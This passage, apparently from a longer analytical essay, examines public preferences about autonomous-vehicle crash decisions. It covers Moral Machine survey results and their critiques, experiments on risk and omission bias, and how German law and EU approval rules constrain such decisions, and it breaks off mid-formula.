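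People might claim to be more selfless than they are, so Mayer and colleagues tested this in a fifth experiment with 1,380 people. Every participant was a lone pedestrian facing a car with five people in it. One group said directly whether the car should kill the five to save them. The others saw that statement beside a harmless one, such as "I was born in November or December", and reported only whether both or neither were true, or exactly one. Nobody could work out an individual's opinion from that answer. But the researchers knew that about 15.8% of Germans have birthdays in those months, so they could recover the share for the whole group. If *π* is the share who would save themselves, *p* the share with such a birthday and *q* the share answering "both or neither", then

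*q* = *πp* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *p*), which gives *π* = (1 − *p* − *q*) / (1 − 2*p*)

With *p* = 0.158, a *q* of 57% would mean that about 40% of people want the car to save them. A second version with the wording "between January and October" checked whether people had followed the instructions.

The direct question gave 41.0% and the indirect one 40.1%. Mayer and colleagues conclude that a wish to look good did not produce the selfless answers. Given the standard errors of 2.3 and 2.4 points, respondents could still have understated self-protection by five or six points when asked directly, but not by enough to make a selfish majority look selfless.

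These differences in viewpoint make it hard to know what "the public" prefers, since most people are passengers on some days and pedestrians on others. Mayer and colleagues mention an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who first asked participants what they would want if they didn't know which person in a dilemma they would be. Those participants then favoured saving the larger number more often in another dilemma. We would expect this result from Harsanyi's version of the veil of ignorance, which Leben rejects.

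### Who answered, and what the dilemmas left out

The Moral Machine's users found the website themselves and were not selected to represent their countries. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their sample as close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people likely to use automated cars early. They defend their results by noting that the clusters match known cultural groupings, and that countries culturally closer to the United States also give answers more similar to American ones (a rank correlation of 0.49).

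These patterns are good evidence that the differences between countries aren't noise, but weaker evidence of how strong any preference is. If the site attracted unusually young people everywhere, the clusters could look just as sensible even though every country's estimated preference for the young was too high. Some national figures are also imprecise, because a country needed only about 100 respondents to be included. If each respondent finished one session, the country's AMCE for age would come from about 200 choices, with a margin of error of roughly ±0.12.

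In the game, it was also certain who was in front of the car and who would die. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the experiment manageable. So the results cannot show how people would weigh a 30% chance of injuring a child against a 25% chance of injuring an adult.

### The option to treat people equally

Forcing people to choose between saving a man and saving a woman doesn't let them answer that sex shouldn't matter. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, compared the choices of about 2,350 British and American participants with and without that option. When forced to choose, 87.7% saved women over men, but 97.9% chose to treat both groups equally when they could. Bigman and Gray also consider a version of the Moral Machine that forces people to choose between black and white pedestrians.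 The totals might reveal a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean that people want cars to discriminate by race.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, object to how the options were worded. Two described killing one group to save another, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. An equally accurate wording of the third would have been that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this in a second study of 843 people, where the third option had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half the questions, but 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore sex and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status. Lawfulness was the exception, with 53.1% preferring to spare people who obeyed the law.

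Awad and colleagues also argue that players who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it, and that the preference would have vanished if millions had done so. But it would have vanished only if nearly everyone had ignored age. As the earlier example shows, an AMCE of 0.49 is compatible with a narrow majority ignoring it.

Their better evidence comes from 585,531 users who, after playing, could set a slider for each of the nine features, with the middle meaning equal treatment. Most did not choose the middle for species, number of lives, age or lawfulness. For status, the most common answer was equality, although the same users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas. The sliders may have made equality a little too hard to express, because each one started at an estimate of the user's preference and the midpoint had no label, while Bigman and Gray's wording may have made it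 too easy. Under both methods, people didn't want cars to take status into account, but the results differ for age, where about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants preferred equal treatment.

"Treat everyone equally" is also too ambiguous for software to follow. Bigman and Gray mean that the car should ignore personal features and decide on other grounds, such as the number of people. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 participants preferred a car that did this to one that also considered age, sex and status. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) uses a newer version of the dilemma with a similar third option, in response to criticism of forced choices, but equates that option with choosing at random. If the choice is between one child and two adults, a car that ignores age and counts people would save the adults, while one that chooses at random would give each side an even chance.

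*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) goes further by offering people four answers to everyday moral dilemmas: the original two, a compromise and a way of reframing the problem. It had only 31 participants across its two-option and four-option experiments, with five judging each dilemma, and the dilemmas weren't about cars. But the idea would suit cars well, because a planner like the one from Munich compares dozens of paths, and a two-option experiment excludes the many that are compromises between braking and swerving.

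### From answers to behaviour

People may not act in a real dilemma as they say they would. Roets, Bostyn and Sevenhant (2018), in *Of Mice, and Men, and Trolleys*, gave people a seemingly real choice to press a button that would divert an electric shock from a group of mice to a single mouse. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that. In this experiment with 208 people, answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict who pressed the button. Bostyn (2019) reports that people chose the smaller total harm more often in the real version than in the hypothetical one. The hypothetical answers were, however, related to how people made the decision. According to the British Psychological Society's *Psychology's favourite moral thought experiment doesn't predict real-world behaviour*, people who had favoured minimising harm in hypothetical dilemmas and then pressed the button did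 so faster and with less doubt.

In a later experiment, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, participants could let two people receive a real, painful shock or have a third person receive it instead. An earlier version of the preprint, *Beyond Hypotheticals*, reports 438 participants. They had answered hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier, as one of the researchers explains in Psyche's *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. This time the answers predicted behaviour moderately well. This result seems to deserve more weight than the one with mice, since the hypothetical dilemmas were also about people.

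Each participant faced the choice twice, and about a third switched the second time, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Machines also apply a trade-off rule repeatedly, like the rule that always sent the fleet towards the cyclist. A survey of unrelated one-off dilemmas cannot show whether people want to alternate who is harmed.

Virtual reality makes the scene more vivid without hurting anyone. Mayer and colleagues report that in a simulated driving study, *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), people became more willing to sacrifice themselves as the number they could save rose from one to five, but not beyond five. They also describe an experiment by Kallioinen and colleagues, who placed participants in a virtual car or on the road in front of it. Passengers were less willing than pedestrians to have the car go off a cliff, but both groups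 preferred the option that saved the most lives. These results resemble those from simple drawings, so drawings are probably a fairly good guide to what people choose on a screen, although people in a headset still know that nobody will die.

*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of such studies, quotes the view that any ethical system for a given context should copy human decisions made in that context. This is a doubtful ideal for cars, because one advantage of deciding in advance is that nobody has to decide in a panic, and software that imitated panicked drivers would lose that advantage. Split-second choices are useful for predicting how drivers will behave. A trade-off rule should depend more on what people think is right after reflection, and on whether they would ride in a car or walk near it once they knew the rule.

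### From survey results to a trade-off rule

Awad and colleagues don't want policymakers simply to follow their data. They note that a German ethics commission opposed distinctions by age, contrary to one of the strongest preferences they found. They advise any government that sides with the commission to be ready to explain that position when an automated car kills a child. The data are well suited to preparing for this, because they help predict which rules people would find outrageous.

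Keeling's defence of imagined cases helps with the separate question of whether the outrage would be justified. One objection, which he calls the Moral Difference Argument, is that such cases leave out things that matter in real crashes, including who caused the danger and what a manufacturer owes its passengers. Keeling replies that no set of imagined cases provides the whole answer, but a case can still show that one feature matters, even if others matter too. This seems right, but it leaves open how features combine. The Moral Machine shows that people care how many lives are saved. Kauppinen thinks responsibility should take priority over numbers in his case of the three students who jump into the road, and an average over millions of mixed cases cannot settle whether he is right.

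The Impossible Deliberation Argument is that software which learns from examples cannot follow rules taken from trolley cases. This applies less to planners with a written cost function. Keeling considers the argument decisive against programs like Leben's, which take such a case as input and return a verdict, partly because a car won't know everyone's chance of survival. He thinks philosophers should instead help engineers understand what makes an action right.

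He cites a principle from the philosopher Frances Kamm as an example. It permits Thomson's bystander to turn the trolley, because the turn itself saves the five people and the one death is a side effect. It forbids pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley, because killing him is then the means of saving them. By that standard, ramming the skidding motorcyclist to protect the crowd on the pavement looks worse than swerving away from a crowd and hitting a cyclist. A cost function that contains only probabilities and severities treats the two alike, as did the Moral Machine, which did not vary whether a death was a means or a side effect.

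Himmelreich objects that we face a social choice, which in social choice theory calls for a procedure that combines everyone's rankings of the policies into one collective ranking. Keeling calls this the Wrong Question Argument. He replies that a majority can favour an immoral rule. He also points out that laws against theft and murder rest partly on moral arguments, and that the public accepts them.

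A recent use of the Moral Machine data shows that a procedure based only on preferences still leaves much to its designers. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) tests a method of collective consent by treating each country as one voter. A country approves a policy if its preferences match the policy on more than half of the random dilemmas about which it has a strong opinion. A country could therefore disagree with the policy on 49% of those dilemmas and still count as consenting, and China would have no more say than Luxembourg. Somebody has to justify these rules, and using another survey to settle them would raise the same problem.

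Averages can also become a standard without anyone defending them. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how closely language models match human preferences by comparing their nine AMCEs with those of Moral Machine users. A model that gave no weight to social status would score worse on that measure, although the users themselves rejected the preference for status when they could state their views openly. *Goodness behind a wheel*, which uses realistic traffic simulations instead of sacrificial dilemmas, describes a "hybrid" approach in which expert judgment supplements lay intuitions. Experts could filter out preferences like the one for status, provided they gave reasons that the public could examine.

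Most of these experiments also assume that the car should decide. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) reports two experiments, with 254 and 269 people, in which participants preferred to leave the decision to a human driver, but at level 4 there may be no driver.

Even a government that wanted to follow the public exactly could not copy an AMCE into a cost function. If everyone valued a child's life just 1% more than an adult's, they would all save the child in a choice between one child and one adult, with everything else equal, and the AMCE would be 1. It would also be 1 if they valued the child's life a hundred times more. A planner needs to know how much extra risk to an adult the public would accept to reduce a child's risk by a given amount, and researchers can find that out only by including probabilities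 in the choices they present.

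## How moral judgments change when the outcome is uncertain

People judging a dilemma with certain outcomes only have to decide which outcome is worse, but when the outcomes are uncertain, they must also weigh how likely a crash is against how bad it would be. Suppose an empty automated car is driving between a car with five people in it and a car with one. It is least likely to hit either if it stays in the middle. If it moves towards the car with one person, a collision becomes more likely but would probably kill fewer people. A car programmed to avoid crashes would therefore take a different position on the road from one programmed to avoid deaths.

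Krügel (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Munich, argues that most researchers have studied only half of this problem. Ethicists ask who should suffer once a crash is certain, while engineers try to make crashes less likely. Road authorities already weigh likelihood against severity when they replace a junction with a roundabout, accepting more crashes overall so that fewer are serious.

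Krügel thinks moral theories offer limited help. A strict duty never to raise anyone's risk would make ordinary social life almost impossible. If we add up expected harm instead, a 1% chance of killing five people is as bad as a 5% chance of killing one, since both come to 0.05 deaths, but many people would try harder to prevent the larger disaster. Krügel therefore thinks researchers should ask the public, because the public lives with these risks.

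### Staying in the lane or swerving

*How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) describes a car with a pedestrian suddenly in its path. The car can brake in its lane and risk hitting the pedestrian, or brake and swerve right and risk hitting a bystander on the pavement. In the first experiment, 872 participants recruited through Mechanical Turk read that the chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%. Some read that the chance of hitting the bystander was 50%, while others read that the car's systems could not estimate that chance.

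*To crash or swerve?* (2018), a summary from the Society for Risk Analysis, reports that more than 85% of participants preferred the car to stay in its lane, and about 70% still did when the bystander's risk was unknown. Nobody wanted the car to swerve if that raised the chance of a collision from 20% to 50%. When the chance was 50% either way, people still found staying more acceptable. Meder and colleagues conclude that people see braking in the lane as a reasonable default, even when it does not minimise the expected loss.

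If a fleet met each of the three situations with known risks 1,000 times, cars that followed this default and always stayed in their lane would hit 200, 500 and 800 people, or 1,500 in total. Cars that always took the less likely collision would hit 200, 500 and 500, or 1,200. The default would therefore cause 300 more collisions, all in the situation where the pedestrian faces the 80% risk. But the default needs no risk estimates, while choosing the less likely collision requires accurate estimates for both people within a fraction of a second.

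In the second experiment, 766 people judged the car's behaviour after learning the outcome. If the car had stayed in its lane, the outcome made no difference to what they thought it should do. If it had swerved, about 40% preferred swerving when the car hit nobody, but fewer than 20% did when it hit someone, even though the information available to the car beforehand was the same in both cases.

### The chance of a crash against the number of victims

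Meder's dilemmas had one person on each side, so they could not show whether people would accept a higher chance of a crash to make it less severe. Krügel and Uhl (2022) put five people on one side and one on the other in *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*. They ran three studies with 1,011 American residents, each of whom saw a single dilemma.

In the first two studies, a trolley was heading for five people but could turn towards one. The researchers then gave the five a growing chance of escape. The table combines some results from Krügel's thesis with the expected number of deaths in each case.

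| Chance that the trolley kills the five | Expected deaths if it continues | Expected deaths if it turns | Share who wanted it to turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.00 | 1 | 92% |
| 99% | 4.95 | 1 | 91% |
| 20% | 1.00 | 1 | 49% |

Hardly anyone let the trolley continue when the five people had a 1% chance of escape, although anyone who cared only about the chance of an accident would have done so. Opinion split almost evenly when both choices had the same expected number of deaths, which is consistent with people weighing probability and severity together.

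The share of participants who turned the trolley fell gradually as the five became more likely to escape. If participants had been strictly minimising expected deaths, they would all have turned it until the expected deaths from each option were equal. Some presumably gave extra weight to the chance that nobody would die, which existed only if the trolley stayed on course.

In the third study, an empty self-driving car approached a narrowing in the road and had to put either five road workers or a single worker at risk. The chance of an accident was 1% for the single worker and between 0.2% and 1% for the five. When the chances were equal, 90% of participants put the single worker at risk, and this share fell as the risk to the five fell, much as it had with the trolley. Nyholm and Smids, whom Keeling quotes, expected reasoning about risk to be a different kind of reasoning. These results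 suggest that reasoning changes gradually, at least for people who are not in danger themselves.

### Choosing a position between two road users

Most traffic situations offer more than two options. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, a preprint of their 2024 study, Krügel and Uhl (2022) let a representative German sample of 1,807 people move a self-driving car sideways between two other road users, in 99 small steps. Red bars showed how the chance of hitting each road user changed. These chances were always very small, and the total chance of a collision was lowest in the middle. Any collision would kill everyone involved. Each participant saw one of 29 situations, which varied the number of people in the other cars, whether there was a cyclist on the right, and whether the participant was riding in the self-driving car.

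On average, participants moved the self-driving car away from the vehicle with more people in it, but the effect was modest. When the self-driving car was empty, they shifted it by about nine steps when the split between the other vehicles changed from equal numbers to five against one.

Nine steps out of 99 may look like a weak concern for the extra lives, but minimising expected deaths doesn't require a large shift either. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of hitting a car at distance *d* is proportional to *e*^(−*kd*), where *k* measures how quickly distance makes the car safer. With *N*₁ people on one side and *N*₂ on the other, expected deaths are lowest when

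*N*₁*e*^(−*kd*₁) = *N*₂*e*^(−*kd*₂), which gives *d*₁ − *d*₂ = ln(*N*₁/*N*₂) / *k*

With five people on one side, one on the other, and an invented *k* of 0.1 per step, the position that minimizes expected deaths is about eight steps from the middle. Whatever the value of *k*, moving from the middle to the best position raises the total chance of a collision by 34% and lowers expected deaths by 25%. A manufacturer that followed this rule would therefore have to defend a car that crashed more often than it needed to.

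Participants positioned the car in much the same way whether or not they imagined themselves inside it. They seemed to accept a little extra danger to protect a larger number of strangers, which conflicts with Bonnefon and colleagues' finding that people want to buy a car that protects them. They had also understood the choice. In a follow-up, 51 of them had to find the safest position for themselves, and on average they put the car exactly in the middle.

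The size of the risk may explain the conflict. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) asked Americans to program their own car for a tunnel in which five pedestrians suddenly cross. The car could hit the wall and endanger its driver, or drive on and endanger the pedestrians. In one experiment with 94 people, the risk of serious injury was always the same for the driver as for each pedestrian, and it varied between 10% and 90%. Driving on always meant five times as many expected injuries, so someone trying to minimize them would choose the wall every time. But fewer people chose the wall as the risk rose.

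In another experiment, 111 people set the level of pedestrian risk above which their car would hit the wall. This threshold rose more slowly than the risk to the driver, so participants would protect the five pedestrians even when each faced somewhat less risk than the driver. People thus seem willing to accept a small risk for others, but less willing to accept a large one.

The German result calls for caution because participants only imagined the risk and the survey excluded people who misunderstood the task. Only 1,807 of the 4,104 people who started answered both control questions correctly. Among participants with an empty car, those who solved a short puzzle that rewards reflection also gave more weight to the number of passengers. These exclusions may therefore have made the public look slightly more concerned with numbers than it is, although solving the puzzle made no clear difference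 in the other situations.

A larger study, *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025), supports the main finding. Of almost 11,000 participants in eight countries, the vast majority weighed probability against severity, with little difference between countries. Whether participants were in the car themselves made little difference in any country. The German participants in the earlier study had given cyclists slightly more room, but in the international study cyclists received no more than their greater vulnerability would justify. The agreement between countries contrasts with the Moral Machine results, but it is less surprising than that contrast suggests, because the study concerned the likelihood and severity of accidents, not whether a car should favour the young or people of high status.

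### Default actions and harmful omissions

Meder's participants could have had several reasons to keep the car in its lane. Pedestrians expect cars to stay off the pavement, and the bystander had done nothing to create the danger. Braking in a straight line is also easier to control. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, by Davnall, adds that swerving into the oncoming lane risks a collision at a much higher relative speed, and that the car's sensors would have to scan further ahead, with less certainty, to confirm the lane was clear.

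People might also judge harm by action more harshly than the same harm by omission, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) repeated a classic experiment on this with 313 Americans. In one story, a tennis player knew that his opponent was allergic to an ingredient in the house salad dressing. Some participants read that he recommended the dressing, and others that he kept quiet while his opponent ordered it. The opponent fell ill in both versions.

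In this story and a second one, about an eyewitness, participants rated the harmful action as more immoral than the omission by a little under half a standard deviation, so the average rating of the action was harsher than about two-thirds of the ratings of the omission. They also saw the action as more intentional and as more of a cause of the harm. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found a similar effect (0.45), but with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.77) and some signs that journals had favoured positive results.

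The bias was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions, which may be why it is hard to find in some choices about vehicles. Half of Krügel and Uhl's participants turned the trolley even when this saved no lives on average, and in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* it hardly mattered who would die if the car stayed on course. People may be willing to choose to swerve but still condemn a swerve that goes wrong.

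Most dilemmas can't separate a dislike of action from respect for a rule, because obeying the rule usually means doing nothing. *Beyond Trolleyology* illustrates this with the case of pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five people, where anyone who opposes killing him does nothing. In an altered version, he is already falling and somebody could grab his arm, but his death would save the five. A person who respects the rule would grab him, while a person who dislikes acting would still do nothing.

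Researchers could do the same with cars by making the road bend, so that staying in the lane requires steering and holding the wheel straight takes the car onto the pavement. If people still preferred staying in the lane, they would be favoring a rule of the road rather than inaction.

### Unknown probabilities and lack of control

Many people prefer a known risk to an unknown one. In the standard example, they would rather bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, even when they can choose which colour to bet on. This dislike of unknown probabilities should make people less willing to let a car swerve towards a bystander when it cannot estimate the risk to that person.

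Meder's results don't show that people treat an unknown risk as worse than a 50% risk. If they did, the share who preferred staying should have risen when the bystander's risk was unknown, but it was about 70%, compared with the general figure of more than 85%. The comparison is rough because the summary doesn't give the pedestrian risks behind each figure. Some people may have guessed that the bystander would probably escape. Meder and colleagues also found that answers varied less with the pedestrian's risk when the bystander's was unknown, as we would expect if people fall back on a default when they cannot compare the risks.

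People also tend to fear a risk more when they don't control it, and a passenger in a self-driving car has given up control. The driving experiments are poor evidence on this point because their participants had a kind of control that a robotaxi passenger lacks. The Germans who imagined riding in the car also chose its position, and de Melo's participants programmed their own vehicles. Without that control, they might have been less generous. Researchers could test this by asking two groups to imagine being passengers with the same position on the road and the same risk, and telling one group that they had chosen the position and the other that the manufacturer had.

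### Better-than-average drivers and the demand for safer machines

Slotkin (2026), a neurosurgeon who writes about trust in autonomous systems, says in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that nearly all drivers believe they are better than average. He says psychologists have found this belief in several countries and over decades, and argues that it leads people to compare a new technology with an idealised version of themselves.

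Most drivers can be right to believe they are safer than average. If nine drivers have one crash each and a tenth has eleven, the average is two crashes, and nine of the ten drivers have fewer. But no more than half of drivers can be safer than the median driver, so if nearly everyone claims to be, many of them are wrong.

This kind of mistake raises the level of safety people demand. A driver might have an average risk of 100, in arbitrary units, but believe her risk is 70. An automated car with a risk of 80 would make her safer, but she would think it made her less safe. She would refuse to switch until the car's risk fell below 70.

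Some machines are now too safe for this to explain all the resistance. Slotkin cites Waymo's own figures, which cover more than 220 million miles and show 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers have on the same roads. He adds that peer-reviewed analyses have reached similar conclusions. A driver would have to believe she was about 17 times safer than average to think herself safer than such a car. Anyone who still refuses to use one must doubt the figures or care about something besides the number of injuries.

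The belief is also irrelevant to pedestrians' demands. A pedestrian's own driving skill does not protect her from a car that someone else is driving. She should compare the machine with drivers in general, including those who are drunk or looking at a phone.

### Errors to correct and values to respect

A designer could test each of these patterns by asking whether people would keep the preference if they had accurate information. The driver who overestimates her skill is mistaken about a fact and might change her mind if she saw her own record. Slotkin thinks the resulting double standard causes deaths by delaying vehicles that would prevent them. If so, designers should explain the evidence rather than treat the inflated demand as a moral limit.

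Strict safety demands can also reflect people's values. Koopman and Widen argue that an automated vehicle needs more than a lower total risk to be acceptably safe. Among other things, it must not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive in ways that would be negligent in a human. Suppose, with invented figures, that automated cars reduced road deaths in a city from 100 a year to 60 but raised pedestrian deaths from 20 to 30. A pedestrian could understand that total deaths had fallen and still ask why she should face more risk to make other people safer. Better statistics would not resolve her objection, because it is about how the risk is distributed.

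There are two reasons for a car to stay in its lane by default: people on the pavement can plan around that rule, and it still works when the software's estimates are poor. But the rule also leaves a pedestrian in the road at 80% risk when swerving would put someone else at 50% risk. Anyone who trusted those estimates and didn't know which of the two people they would be would want the car to swerve. A designer could compromise by letting the car swerve only when that would at least halve the estimated risk. The car would then stay in its lane if swerving lowered the risk from 80% to 50%, but swerve if it lowered the risk to 30%. Test data on the software's errors could justify part of that margin. The designer would have to defend the rest as a value judgment that gives extra weight to the safety of an uninvolved bystander.

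Preferring inaction for its own sake is harder to defend in an automated car, because the trajectory planner selects driving straight on just as it selects swerving. People see harmful actions as more intentional than harmful omissions and more of a cause of the harm, but the car, like Foot's tram driver, injures somebody whichever path it takes.

Caution about unknown risks is reasonable if it leads to a useful precaution, such as slowing down before a place the sensors can't see. It is less useful in the last second before a crash, when the software has to give the unknown risk some value. People want control partly because they believe they are safer holding the wheel, which crash records can disprove, and partly because they think they should have a say in the risks they face. Safer software doesn't give them that say, though public consultation on the trade-off rule might.

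### Supervisors and reviewers with the same biases

Human supervisors share this psychology, whether they are in the car or a control room. Omission bias gives them a reason to hold back, since people are likely to judge them more harshly for an intervention that injures someone than for letting the car cause the same injury. Meder's second experiment suggests another reason, because supervisors can expect the outcome to affect how others judge their decision more if they steer out of the lane than if they leave the car braking in its lane.

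Overconfidence has the opposite effect. Suppose a car's planned manoeuvre has a 20% chance of ending in a collision. The supervisor takes over because he thinks this will lower the chance to 15%, but it actually raises it to 30%. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. A supervisor might override the car in ordinary traffic, where he feels competent, and hesitate in an emergency, where a mistake would bring more blame.

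A supervisor on board may also be one of the people at risk. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, participants considered dilemmas in which either a car's occupants or pedestrians would be harmed, from the position of an occupant, a pedestrian or an observer. They judged self-driving cars similarly from all three positions, but their judgments of human drivers varied with the position. Handing the choice from the software to a driver could therefore make the result more controversial, even if the manoeuvre were the same.

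Designers and reviewers have these biases too, but they have time to guard against them. A manufacturer could measure how often its supervisors' interventions reduce risk. Reviewers could judge the car's manoeuvre from the data it had at the time, and write down their verdict before learning whether it hit anyone.

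## How laws and approval rules settle crash decisions in advance

A legislature can set part of the trade-off rule itself instead of leaving it all to the manufacturer. Germany was the first country to do this for driverless vehicles, and the European Union then wrote similar limits into its approval rules. Both drew on the work of an ethics commission whose members agreed on how to weigh children against adults but not on how to weigh larger groups of people against smaller ones.

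### The German Ethics Commission

The German transport minister set up the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it, and its members included lawyers, philosophers and representatives of religious denominations. Three rules in its 2017 report directly concern unavoidable accidents.

Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. Rule 8 says that a real choice between one life and another depends on the particular situation, so nobody can standardise it or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law, but a court may find him not culpable. The court can do this because it judges afterwards, knowing the circumstances. The commission warned programmers not to turn such verdicts into general instructions.

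Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the rule, people who help create traffic risks "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

The commission's members could not agree on a consistent justification for the part about numbers of victims. The Constitutional Court had ruled that the state may not shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground, because this would treat the innocent passengers as mere instruments. The commission considered the argument that programming a car is different because the programmer doesn't know who the victims will be. On this view, software that lowers everyone's risk equally serves the interests of all road users beforehand, including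 those the car later hits. The commission still refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, but it left open a possible exception for cases in which several people are already in immediate danger.

Suppose a car is heading for three pedestrians, and the only turn it can make would hit one of them instead of all three. The exception might allow that turn. In the earlier case of the child who runs into the road, the adult on the pavement is in no danger unless the car steers towards the kerb, so Rule 9 would keep the car in its lane.

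### What became law

Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act, in force since July 2021, requires a driverless vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that is designed to avoid and reduce harm and that gives human life the highest priority. If a danger to human life is unavoidable, the system must not weigh lives by personal characteristics. The Library of Congress's *Germany*, a summary of the Act, gives age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples, but the clause itself lists none, and these come from Germany's ethics commission.

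The legislature left out both the ban on offsetting victims and the protection of uninvolved people. A government decree of June 2022 then added what lawyers call the "Mercedes rule", a response to the Mercedes manager who had said his company's cars should save the person inside. Under this rule, the vehicle may not treat protecting people outside it as less important than protecting its occupants.

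Two months later, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set conditions for approving fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles and robotaxis that operate in a fixed area. Level 3 cars come under a separate regulation. Three points in Annex II deal with emergencies:

- When a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system may not weight people by personal characteristics (2.1.1.1).
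- It may not subordinate the protection of human life outside the vehicle to that of human life inside (2.1.1.2).
- Its strategy for avoiding or mitigating a collision "should" take the vulnerability of the road users into account (2.1.2).

The first two use "shall", which makes them stricter than the third.

All three are still in force. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) changed some definitions and two points about assessment, and added an annex on valet parking, in which a car parks itself, but left Annex II unchanged. Its main purpose was to let manufacturers sell self-parking cars in unlimited numbers. For other fully automated vehicles, the EU's small-series scheme still limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year.

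### Applying the EU text to particular choices

| The car must endanger | What the EU text settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| a child or an adult, at equal risk | age may not count | how to choose instead |
| one person or three | nothing explicit | whether numbers may or must count |
| one person with a 10% chance of dying or another with a 40% chance | the duty to minimise risks favours the 10% option | whether it matters who was already in danger |
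| its occupant or a pedestrian | the pedestrian may not rank lower | whether the pedestrian may rank higher |
| someone crossing illegally or someone obeying the law | nothing explicit | whether breaking a traffic rule is a personal characteristic |

In the first case, a car may not steer towards the adult on the grounds that the child has more years to live, even though saving the young was among the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine. It could draw lots, brake in its lane or decide on some other basis unrelated to age. The ban still allows software to recognise children and drive more carefully near them, because slowing down in case a child runs out doesn't move danger onto anyone else. The regulation requires makers of valet parking systems to pay special attention to avoiding children and prams.

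Whether the car may hit one person to spare three depends on how we read the duty to "minimise risks to safety of the vehicle occupants and other road users". Suppose each person the car endangers has a 50% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is then 0.5 if it steers towards the one and 1.5 if it steers towards the three, so a duty to minimise the total risk means sparing the three. If the duty is instead owed to each person separately, it doesn't require adding together the risks to different people.

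Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, criticised the Act for a similar gap. They think it plausible that the Act follows the Kantian view that lives cannot be offset, given the commission's position and the court's rulings, but they want the legislature to state this clearly. They don't want companies to decide, because companies lack the moral legitimacy to do so when ethics gives no unambiguous answer. This is a good reason for a public rule, though it doesn't settle which rule to adopt. Until a rule exists, manufacturers still have to decide, since the planner will pick some path.

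Steering towards a person who would face a 10% chance of death, rather than one who would face a 40% chance, looks like an easy choice if both are standing in the road. If the person facing the lower risk is on the pavement, however, a car that minimises risk will steer towards somebody who was safe. The commission's sentence about non-involved parties would have prevented this, but neither the German Act nor the EU regulation contains it.

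It also matters where the 40% comes from. The car might reach that person at a higher speed, which has nothing to do with who she is, or she might be eighty, with bones that break more easily. An injury model that used her age would estimate risk more accurately, but it would also make the car's choice depend on a personal characteristic. Such a model seems to fit the point about vulnerability but violate the ban. Elsewhere, the regulation gives pedestrians and cyclists as examples of vulnerable road users, so "vulnerability" probably refers to the lack of a vehicle body and not to age. The Munich planner would comply on that reading, because its injury model accounts for a vehicle body but not for age. None of this clearly protects the cyclist with the helmet, since a helmet is equipment and probably not a personal characteristic.

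Discussing jaywalkers, Kriebitz and colleagues doubt that obeying the law in a given situation is a characteristic comparable to ethnicity, age or body size. A planner may discount the risk to people who caused the danger, as Kauppinen's principle would sometimes require, if obeying the law isn't such a characteristic, but not if it is. This question probably matters more on real roads than the choice between a child and an adult, because people often cross where they shouldn't.

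The rule about occupants forbids favouring them over people outside the car, but it allows the reverse. A car could give pedestrians twice the weight of its passengers, or equal weight, and still comply. The rule also appears under a heading about emergencies, whereas a planner can favour its occupants in ordinary traffic by driving slightly closer to cyclists than to trucks. For ordinary driving, the regulation requires safe speeds, appropriate distances and the "highest priority" for human life. But the car must also avoid disrupting traffic, so the manufacturer still decides how much delay to accept in exchange for less risk.

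### When the car may stop trying to avoid a collision

The regulation is much more exact about which collisions a car has to avoid. If a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian enters its lane, the car must avoid a collision when the time left before impact is at least

*T* = *v*/(2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2

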